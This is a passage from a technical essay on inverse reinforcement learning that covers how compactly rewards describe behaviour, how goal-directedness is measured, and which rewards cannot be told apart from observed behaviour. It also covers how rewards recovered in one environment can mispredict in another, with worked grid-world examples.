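A robot on a ten-by-ten grid can move up, down, left or right. A deterministic policy assigns one of these four moves to each of the 100 squares. Each assignment takes two bits, so the whole policy takes 200 bits. If the robot is heading for a single square, specifying that square takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

As with the parked van, a change in the surroundings can make the policy wrong without changing the goal. Suppose a wall runs down the middle of the grid with one gap, at the top, and the goal is somewhere on the right. From the left half, the robot has to go up to get through. If someone closes that gap and opens one at the bottom, the best move changes in all ten squares along the left side of the wall. The policy needs rewriting in at least those ten places, but the same 6.6 bits still describe the goal.

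But the 6.6 bits that specify the goal are not enough to reproduce the behaviour. That also requires a planner and the dynamics, which here means a map of the walls. The grid has 180 boundaries between neighbouring squares, each either open or walled, so an arbitrary map takes 180 bits. The planner has to contain the discount factor, the behavioural model and a rule for breaking ties, since on an open grid 81 of the 100 squares have two equally good moves. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the goal, map and planner together take about 1,187 bits, nearly six times as many as the policy.

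The map and the planner need describing only once for all goals on the same map. Each further goal adds 6.6 bits and each further policy adds 200, so the goal-based description becomes shorter at the seventh goal. If the map and planner are already given, as most IRL methods assume, it is shorter from the first goal. Even then, a reward function with a separate number for every square is longer than the policy if each number takes more than two bits.

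A count of bits also ignores the computation needed for planning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that computing the soft-optimal policy for a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Computing the policy from soft Q-values takes only an exponential and some rescaling.

### A reward that fits anything

Obermayer and Muckler's remark about control systems holds for policies too: some reward makes any policy optimal, however aimless. Take the reward that gives 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else:

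$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that follows π collects 1 at every step, for a return of 10, and any departure from π earns less. If a policy is noisy and gives every action a nonzero probability, a soft-optimal agent with an entropy weight of 1 and the reward log π(a | s) reproduces it exactly. So an analyst could choose the actions in the 100 squares by rolling dice and still find a reward that explains them.

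This reward contains the whole policy, so it takes the same 200 bits to write. It is also no use in a changed environment, because it still rewards the robot for going up after the gap in the wall has moved.

Fitting a short reward can be stronger evidence of a goal because there are few short rewards. If the map, the planner and the tie-breaking rule are fixed, each reward leads to one policy. The rewards that take *k* bits to write then account for at most 2ᵏ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible policies, so a policy chosen at random fits one of them with a probability of at most 2ᵏ⁻²⁰⁰. For the 100 single-square goals, that probability is less than one in 10⁵⁸. For rewards as long as the policy, *k* is 200 and the bound is 1, so a perfect fit alone is no evidence of a goal. In the three-square corridor, fitting even a short goal is weak evidence, because the three possible goal squares account for three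 of the only eight policies.

A random policy is a weak baseline, though, and a fair test has to compare short goals with short rules that involve no goal. The rule "move right in every square" takes two bits and no planner, and on an open grid a robot that follows it reaches the right-hand column as reliably as one that plans to get there. Shortness also can't settle how to divide a description between the reward and the planner, which becomes a serious problem once the agent may be irrational.

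### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases such a test on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses the system's physical workings, while the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position. Yet a mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

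Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices half the prior probability each and apply Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(\text{record})}{M_{\text{agent}}(\text{record}) + M_{\text{device}}(\text{record})}$$

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over possible goals, and M_device is the same average over possible reactive rules. In the most general version, each goal or rule has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so longer descriptions start with less weight.

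The experiments used a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a best step towards it, except when it makes an error, which happens at an unknown rate. A device responds only to its last move and what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations, and the device has a usual response to each. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probability of each path, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

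| Path | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then another (agents keep one goal) | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path (agents may switch goals) | 64.5 | 30.3 |
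| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1 for the robot that goes straight to the magenta balloon, and a device by more than 200 million to 1 for the one that runs in circles. Even the wasteful trip to the blue balloon counts as goal-directed, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule explains the trip less well than a goal does.

The results also depend on which goals and rules Orseau and colleagues included. The robot that changed its goal is classed as an agent if agents may switch goals, and otherwise as a device. The robot that turns at walls might have the goal of avoiding them, but that goal wasn't included. The test can only divide the probability between the two classes, so it can strongly favour one when neither fits. For example, it gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device, although giving every move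 a one in four chance would have scored about 139, better than either class.

In these experiments, the map and the planner don't count towards the length of an agent's description. Orseau and colleagues discuss what would happen if the devices included every possible computer program. Some of those programs are planners, so every agent would also be a device with a description longer by some fixed number of bits, *c*. The odds in favour of an agent could then never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long the record. One remedy is a prior that also penalises computing time, which makes devices that plan less probable. But then nearly everything may look like an agent, because agents still incur no penalty for planning, so they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate. Whether something is classed as an agent therefore depends partly on how heavily the analyst penalises planning.

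### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the mechanical rival and ask how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a reward R in a Markov decision process, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_R(\pi) = \max_{\beta} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

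Here |A| is the number of actions, and π_β is the policy of a soft-optimal agent whose reward is R multiplied by β. As before, β sets how reliable the agent is. The formula uses the β that best predicts the real behaviour, so an agent doesn't have to be competent to count as goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on one side and nothing on the other, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the model also gives the cheese an 80% probability, and the average log-probability of the mouse's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each side a 50% probability yields −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

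Doubling every reward doesn't change the MEG score, because halving β then gives the same policy. The simpler method of plugging the reward straight into maximum causal entropy IRL lacks this property, so it rates a mouse that always finds the cheese as more goal-directed if the cheese is worth 2 than if it is worth 1. MEG is zero for any reward that the agent's actions can't affect. Oddly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the reward of getting it, because β can be negative.

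If the analyst doesn't know the reward, MEG is the highest score that any reward in a chosen class achieves. The trivial reward is again a problem, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a reward on its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the reward depend only on other variables, such as the squares that the agent visits. They mention penalising complicated rewards as an alternative. Leaving out the actions works on a grid but helps less with a language model, whose actions are the text it produces. MacDermott and colleagues accept that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't reveal much.

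"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid in which the agent has to get from one top corner to the other while the wind pushes it towards a cliff along the top edge. MEG fell towards zero as the policy became more random. In a second test, the policy stayed optimal but the task was made easier by extending the goal region along the edges of the grid. MEG for the true reward fell, because more policies would have done well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that reward. MEG for the best reward found stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did. An analyst who took the highest-scoring reward to be the agent's goal would be wrong, even with an optimal agent and an excellent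 fit.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Some of its cases seem harmless. For example, wandering at random is as good a way as any to get cheese in a maze that has none, but zero looks like the right score for every behaviour there. The paper's point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. The problem is more than verbal, since the measure in CliffWorld scored a narrower goal higher than the true one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but the score can still be useful, and Orseau and colleagues had already called their own probability subjective.

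*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a given task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can therefore build a poor tower and still score 1. The evaluator has to know the task beforehand, so the measure can't uncover an unknown goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal representations. This lets an evaluator judge the agent's choices against its possibly mistaken representation of its surroundings.

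### Are real rewards simple?

The reward for reaching a goal square on a grid is simple because someone designed it that way. Whether the rewards for real tasks are simple is an empirical question, and some of the best evidence comes from a puzzle about training language models.

A developer who has collected human preferences between pairs of texts can train a language model on them directly, or first fit a reward model to them and then train the language model to score well on it. Fitting a reward model can't add any information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards. In practice, fitting a reward model first works better. On a summarisation task, with the same data, starting model and optimiser, it raised the win rate by 10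 to 12 percentage points.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward takes less data to learn than the policy. They compare this to a maze, where learning the reward only requires seeing that people prefer paths that reach the goal without crossing a wall, but learning the policy requires knowing the best direction in every cell.

To test this, they removed the difference in difficulty between learning the reward and learning the policy in two ways. First, they limited summaries to two words, and the advantage of learning a reward first shrank to about one point at most. Second, they replaced human preferences with a score that counts, roughly, how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and the advantage disappeared. A reward model for that score has to memorise the references, and a policy that has memorised them can get a high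 score by copying them, so the reward is no simpler than the policy.

Swamy and colleagues also tested reward models built from a policy's own log-probabilities, much like the trivial log π reward above. These predicted held-out preferences less accurately than ordinary reward models with the same underlying network and data. Reward models much smaller than the language model were almost as good as full-sized ones at picking out its best summaries. These results are good evidence that the reward was easier to learn, but weaker evidence that it was short, since the reward models were still neural networks that nobody could write out in a few lines. They were also learned from stated preferences rather than from observed behaviour.

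Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, recovered rewards that people can read. A language model is given recordings of an expert's behaviour and writes candidate rewards as Python programs. A search keeps the programs that best separate the expert's states from those of a random agent, and the language model revises them using cases where they fail. On BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with tasks such as going to a red ball, eight expert trajectories per task were enough. An agent trained on a single recovered reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. A standard neural imitation method reached 31% with 2,000 trajectories per task.

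The programs aren't always short, however. The one for setting a timer on an Android phone runs to about 220 lines, though the instruction fits in a sentence. Most of the code works out what time the user asked for and what time is on the screen. The goal itself is short. It gives some credit for opening the timer tab, more for each correct digit, and 100 for the right time. Describing the features can therefore take far more bits than describing the preference about them.

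People can check a reward that is written as readable code. One published reward is for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to its comments, the code adds a bonus for negative values of two of the robot's measurements, but it subtracts from the reward instead. GRACE's rewards still trained Hopper nearly as well as the true reward did, so measuring performance would not have revealed the error.

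A simple program can also fit the demonstrations and be wrong about the task. GRACE often produced a reward that did not depend on the order when the task was to open two doors in a set order. It sometimes produced a reward for picking up two balls and dropping them anywhere when the task was to move each into the other's room. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a relevant example of failure easily fixes such errors. But someone has to know which example to add, and in these cases preferring the simpler reward would have meant choosing the wrong one.

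The rewards that Google researchers recovered from road traffic are anything but short. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used 110 million recorded trips on a road network with 200 million states. They compared rewards of several sizes by how often the best route under each one exactly matched the route a driver took. These are the results for driving in nine metropolitan areas, with parameter counts for the worldwide models:

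| Reward | Parameters | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | not given | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| A separate number for every link in the network | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus the separate numbers | about 360 million | 50.3% |

A few thousand parameters capture some of what drivers prefer, but more than half of the total improvement needed the separate numbers. With those numbers, the reward is longer than a policy for any one destination, which needs only one choice for each of the 200 million states. The reward is succinct only because it serves every destination. A table of policies for all of them would need 200 million times 200 million entries, or 4 × 10¹⁶.

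Some of the 360 million numbers don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the route through it carried a large penalty. Drivers preferred that route anyway, and the method gave the gated stretch a large positive reward, which cancelled the error. This reward is a correction to the map, although read literally it would mean that drivers enjoy going through the gate. If someone fixed the map but kept the reward, the planner would apply the correction twice and send too many drivers that way.

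## Which different rewards produce the same behaviour?

In Nottingham, an error in the map made drivers look as if they enjoyed going through a gate. A recovered reward can mislead just as badly when the data contain no errors. Even if the observer knows the agent's whole policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, and has the right behavioural model, many rewards will still fit. Watching for longer can't narrow them down, because they all lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of behaviour unchanged.

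A small example shows how this happens. An agent starts at A, where it can stay or advance to B. From B it can stay or advance to a goal, which ends the run. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal is worth 1 from B and 0.9 from A. Waiting a step first reduces each value by a tenth, so staying has a Q-value of 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A, and the best policy is always to advance.

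### Scale and constants

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. An observer therefore can't infer the scale of the reward from an optimal agent's behaviour. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can infer the scale only if they already know β, because doubling the rewards changes the agent's behaviour in the same way as doubling β.

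Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged if the run never ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1 per step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to every return, whatever the agent does. But in the small world the agent can end the run. If every move before the end earns an extra 1, going straight from A to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while staying at A forever is worth 10, so the agent would never finish.

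### Potential shaping

Reinforcement learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle on a line of squares that loses 1 per move and earns 100 at the goal on the far right. A designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A move right followed by a move left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whom Klassen quotes, had a similar problem when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point.

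The solution is to make the cyclist pay the bonus back when it turns round. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each transition the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. On Klassen's line, a potential that rises by 3 with each square to the right adds 3 to the bicycle's reward for moving right and subtracts 3 for moving left. These changes cancel over a round trip, so going back and forth still loses 2, as it did without the shaping reward.

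Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is to add up the shaped rewards along any run:

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[ R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big]$$

$$G' = G + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Phi(s_t) = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

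The two sums contain the same terms, except that the second also includes the potential of the starting state. The agent gains a state's potential on reaching it and loses the same amount on leaving. If the sum stops after n steps, an extra γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A state that ends the run needs a potential of zero, because the agent never leaves it and so would never lose the potential it gained there.

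The agent can't change where it starts, so it can't do anything about the −Φ(s₀). The same sum, started from any state s, gives

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The Q-values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same and the best actions are still the best. A Boltzmann-rational agent also chooses each action with the same probability as before, since a softmax depends only on the gaps. Skalse and colleagues show that soft Q-values shift in the same way, so a soft-optimal agent doesn't change its behaviour either.

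The proof doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, so shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive scaling, makes some suboptimal policy look optimal in at least one environment. When the environment is fixed, though, other changes can also leave the optimal policies unchanged.

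### An agent that seems to hate its goal

In the small world, the goal must have a potential of zero, but A and B can have any potentials at all. These are the rewards for four choices:

| Potential of A | Potential of B | Stay at A | A to B | Stay at B | B to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −4 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

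The first row is the original reward. In the second, moving from A to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, staying at B earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, and reaching the goal earns 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. Anyone who read these numbers as preferences would conclude that the agent likes arriving at B and dislikes reaching the goal.

The agent still goes to the goal. At B, advancing gives a return of −4, waiting one step and then advancing gives −0.5 − 0.9 × 4 = −4.1, and staying forever gives −0.5 ÷ 0.1 = −5. Advancing is still the best choice, and it beats waiting one step by 0.1, as it did under the original reward. At A, advancing is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 and waiting a step first is worth 0.81, as before. The −4 comes mostly from cancelling the 4.5 that the agent received for getting to B.

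In the third row, the agent appears averse to leaving A, but it leaves at once because staying there forever would give a return of −10, while going to the goal gives −9.1. The last row uses the original values of the two states as potentials. The best actions then all earn exactly zero, and the agent seems to want only to avoid delay. Klassen points out that such a reward would make learning easy, since the agent would no longer have to look ahead.

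An observer who saw the agent's total score for every run might still be unable to rule out the wrong rows. Skalse and colleagues prove that the returns of whole runs are the same under two rewards that differ only by shaping in which the starting state has a potential of zero. Runs here start at A, so the first two rows give every run the same score. For example, the direct route to the goal scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the first and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the second.

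### Moving reward between outcomes

The next change to the reward depends on chance. Suppose the ground at B is slippery, so an agent that advances reaches the goal 80% of the time and otherwise stays at B. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the average reward for advancing is 0.8. With a reward of −1 for reaching the goal and 8 for slipping, the average is the same, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 8 = 0.8. The agent has to choose before it knows whether it will slip, so both rewards lead to the same choice. Under the second reward, however, the agent appears to advance because it hopes to slip.

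Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. Two rewards differ by next-state redistribution if every action in every state has the same expected reward under both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

Transitions that can't happen don't affect these averages, so their rewards can be anything. No action in the small world takes the agent straight from A to the goal, so a reward of a million for that jump fits the behaviour just as well as a penalty of a million.

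The problem formally disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action. Many papers write it that way, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that this loses no generality in a fixed environment, because the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action can be replaced by their average. But that average is correct only for that environment's dynamics, which matters if someone later uses the reward in another environment.

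### Every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent

For a soft-optimal agent, it's possible to write down every reward that fits. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for an action. Taking logarithms of the agent's softmax policy gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s), where α is the entropy weight and V(s) the soft value of the state. The soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Setting the two equal and solving for the reward,

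$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The observer knows the policy, the dynamics, α and γ, so only V is missing. Cao and colleagues prove that any function V gives a reward that produces this policy, so V can't be determined from the behaviour.

To check this, pick any V, compute r from the formula, and try Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) as the soft Q-values. The soft value of a state is then

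$$\alpha \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\right) = V(s) + \alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = V(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Adding r(s, a) to γE[V(s′)] gives back Q(s, a), so the soft Bellman equations hold. They have only one solution, so these are the right Q-values for r, and their softmax is the observed policy.

With V = 0 everywhere and α = 1, the formula gives log π(a | s), a trivial reward that just restates the policy. The other two terms are potential shaping with −V as the potential, averaged over the next state. So any true reward differs from this trivial one only by shaping and redistribution.

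Counting the unknowns shows why. A robot with four moves in each of 100 squares has 400 expected rewards. Its policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, which are the values of V for each square.

Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with first proving the result, for economic models in which hidden shocks make choices look random. Economists usually deal with this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state. In Rust's study of bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. Kang shows that knowing the reward for this *anchor action* is enough to determine all the other rewards.

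Suppose a soft-optimal agent with α = 1 advances 80% of the time at both A and B. Setting V to zero gives a reward of −0.22 for advancing and −1.61 for staying at both places. An analyst who instead assumes that the reward for staying is 0 has to set V to 16.09 at both, which gives a reward of 1.39 for moving from A to B and 15.87 for reaching the goal. The reward for the goal has to be this large because reaching it ends the run, and the agent then stops receiving the bonus for randomness. If the true reward for staying is −0.5, the reward for reaching the goal should be 10.87. An error of 0.5 in the assumed reward for staying therefore produces an error of 5 in the reward for the goal, and no amount of behaviour in this world would reveal it.

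### Noisy agents reveal more than perfect ones

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same policy under either the Boltzmann-rational or the soft-optimal model if and only if they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

In the Boltzmann case, the action probabilities in a state determine the gaps between its Q-values. If two rewards produce the same policy, their Q-values can therefore differ only by a constant in each state. Shaping one of the rewards with these constants as potentials makes the Q-values identical. By the Bellman equation, the expected reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows, so the expected rewards are now identical too. Any remaining difference between the two rewards is redistribution.

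Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states, and redistribution doesn't change expected returns at all. A noisy agent's behaviour therefore reveals how its reward ranks all policies in its environment. An observer who has only seen the agent advance 80% of the time can work out whether it would do better by staying at A forever or by going to B and staying there. Skalse and Abate also prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

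An optimal agent reveals much less. Skalse and Abate describe the rewards that fit it as follows. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state to serve as its value. The reward R then fits if

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality for the agent's best actions and strict inequality for the rest. Choosing ψ gives the same freedom as shaping, and the inequality adds more, because a bad action can be bad by any margin. If the values in the small world stay at 0.9 and 1, staying at A can earn anything below 0.09 and staying at B anything below 0.1.

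This is enough to change how policies are ranked. If we add a penalty of 10 to the original reward for each step spent waiting at A, staying at A forever is worth −100, while going to B and staying there is worth 0. If the penalty applies at B instead, staying at A forever is worth 0 and going to B to stay is worth −90. An optimal agent heads straight for the goal in both cases, so an observer can't infer from its behaviour which kind of waiting is worse for it. Skalse and Abate find that, except in worlds with a single state and two actions, some pairs of rewards always have the same best actions but rank the policies differently.

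| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| The optimal Q-values | Redistribution |
| A Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | Redistribution and shaping |
| The ranking of all policies | Redistribution, shaping and positive scaling |
| Every optimal action in every state | Anything that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |

The last row assumes that the agent shows all its best actions. On an open grid, a robot heading for one corner often has two equally good moves. If it always picks the same one, the observer can't tell whether the other was just as good or much worse. Skalse and Abate prove that such a policy doesn't even determine which actions are optimal.

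Recordings of an optimal agent also leave out the states it never enters. Skalse and colleagues show that rewards in those states are almost unconstrained, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there. On the flower-bed grid, moving from the bed to the door could have a reward of 1,000 if the penalty for rolling into the bed were large enough to cancel it out. Noisy agents eventually try everything they can reach, so recordings of them leave only the rewards for unreachable transitions unconstrained in this way.

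### How far apart are two rewards?

In a test of an IRL method on an agent with a known reward, the ordinary distance between the recovered and known rewards is an unreliable score, because it doesn't measure whether they produce the same behaviour. To calculate this distance, you square the differences between the two rewards' values, add them up and take the square root. The first two rewards in the table for the small world are 6.7 apart but produce identical behaviour. A reward of −1 for reaching the goal is only 2 away from the first, but an agent with that reward never goes to the goal.

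Because rewards can be rescaled, the numerical distance between two rewards is also a poor guide to whether they rank policies alike. A reward and its double can be arbitrarily far apart, yet they rank all policies in the same order. If a reward's values are all tiny, it is numerically close to its negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate's alternative is called STARC, for "standardised reward comparison". It has three steps:

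1. Replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its length, which removes the scale. (Leave it alone if the length is zero, as it is when the agent has no preferences.)
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 when the standardised rewards are exact opposites.

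There are several ways to carry out the first step. Skalse and Abate's usual choice is the smallest reward in the set, but one can also pick any fixed policy, compute its values V^π under the reward in question, and use

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

This works because shaping also changes V^π, and the two changes cancel. If π always advances in the small world, every row of the table becomes the last row, which is −0.09 for staying at A, −0.1 for staying at B and 0 for advancing. The four rewards are therefore at distance 0 from each other. A reward of −1 for the goal becomes 0.09, 0.1 and 0, the exact opposite, so it is at distance 1 from them. A reward of 1 for arriving at B and nothing for the goal is at distance 0.41. Like the original reward, it gives the agent a reason to leave A, but it gives no reason to leave B.

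The distance also limits how much harm a wrong reward can do. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected return of a policy π under rewards R₁ and R₂. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, and someone switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss is at most proportional to the distance d:

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

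The number U is the same for every pair of rewards in a given environment. A bound also holds in the other direction, so when the distance is large, there is some switch to a policy that scores at least as well under R₂ but much worse under R₁. Any other distance with both guarantees agrees with this one up to constant factors.

On this scale, all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent are at distance 0 from each other, but the rewards that fit an optimal agent can be far apart. For example, an optimal agent behaves identically under the reward with a penalty of 10 for waiting at A and the reward with the same penalty for waiting at B, but these two rewards are 0.70 apart when the distance is calculated using the same standard form.

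### Why not take the simplest?

In the environment where the observer recovered the reward, this ambiguity does not lead to worse actions if the behavioural model is right and the policy is fully known. A planner given any reward that fits the behaviour will then find a policy that is optimal under the true reward.

The signs of the individual numbers mean little, and so do comparisons between numbers for different states. But an observer can safely infer from a noisy agent's behaviour how much worse one action is than another in the same state, once future rewards are included. In all four rows of the table, staying is 0.09 worse than advancing at A and 0.1 worse at B, because these gaps don't depend on the potentials.

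The original reward has only one nonzero number and the others look contrived, which may be a good reason to prefer it when explaining a person or an animal. This reason is weaker when the agent is a trained machine, because engineers add shaping on purpose. In one grid-world experiment by Ng and colleagues, which Klassen describes, the agent received a reward of −1 per step and its moves worked about 80% of the time. One of the potentials they tried was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. With that potential, the reward is −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for a step towards the goal and −2.25 for a step away. An observer who watched the trained agent and chose the simplest reward that fitted would probably settle on a fixed penalty per step, which describes the task correctly but isn't the reward the agent was trained on.

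## Why can a reward that fits in one environment mispredict in another?

Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to opposite behaviour after the dynamics change. Arora and Doshi's argument for recovering a reward, that it still applies after such a change, is therefore correct for the true reward but may not hold if the recovered reward is a different one.

Economists rely on this kind of transfer when they forecast the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which taxes new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past data are of little help in predicting what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and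 a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and cut CO₂ emissions. This forecast depends on the assumption that preferences which fit people's choices under the high tax also predict their choices under a tax they have never faced.

### A preference that had no effect

The simplest example of this failure is in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It has two states, 0 and 1, which we can picture as a lamp that is off or on. The agent has two buttons, but neither affects the lamp, which always has a 75% chance of being off at the next step. The true reward is 1 for each step with the lamp on and 0 for each step with it off.

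With a discount factor of 0.9 and an even chance that the lamp starts on, every policy earns 2.75, so a soft-optimal agent presses each button half the time. If the reward were −1 for each step with the lamp on, every policy would earn −2.75, and the agent would behave the same way. The true reward and its negative therefore fit the behaviour equally well, as does any other pair of rewards for the two states.

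Suppose someone rewires the lamp. When it is off, it always comes on at the next step. When it is on, one button leaves it on and the other switches it off. An optimal agent with the true reward leaves it on forever, which is worth 10 if the lamp starts on and 9 if it starts off, or 9.5 on average. An agent with the negative reward switches the lamp off whenever it can, so the lamp alternates between on and off. Under the true reward, this is worth 5.26 if the lamp starts on and 4.74 if it starts off, or 5.0 on average, which is the lowest value any policy can get.

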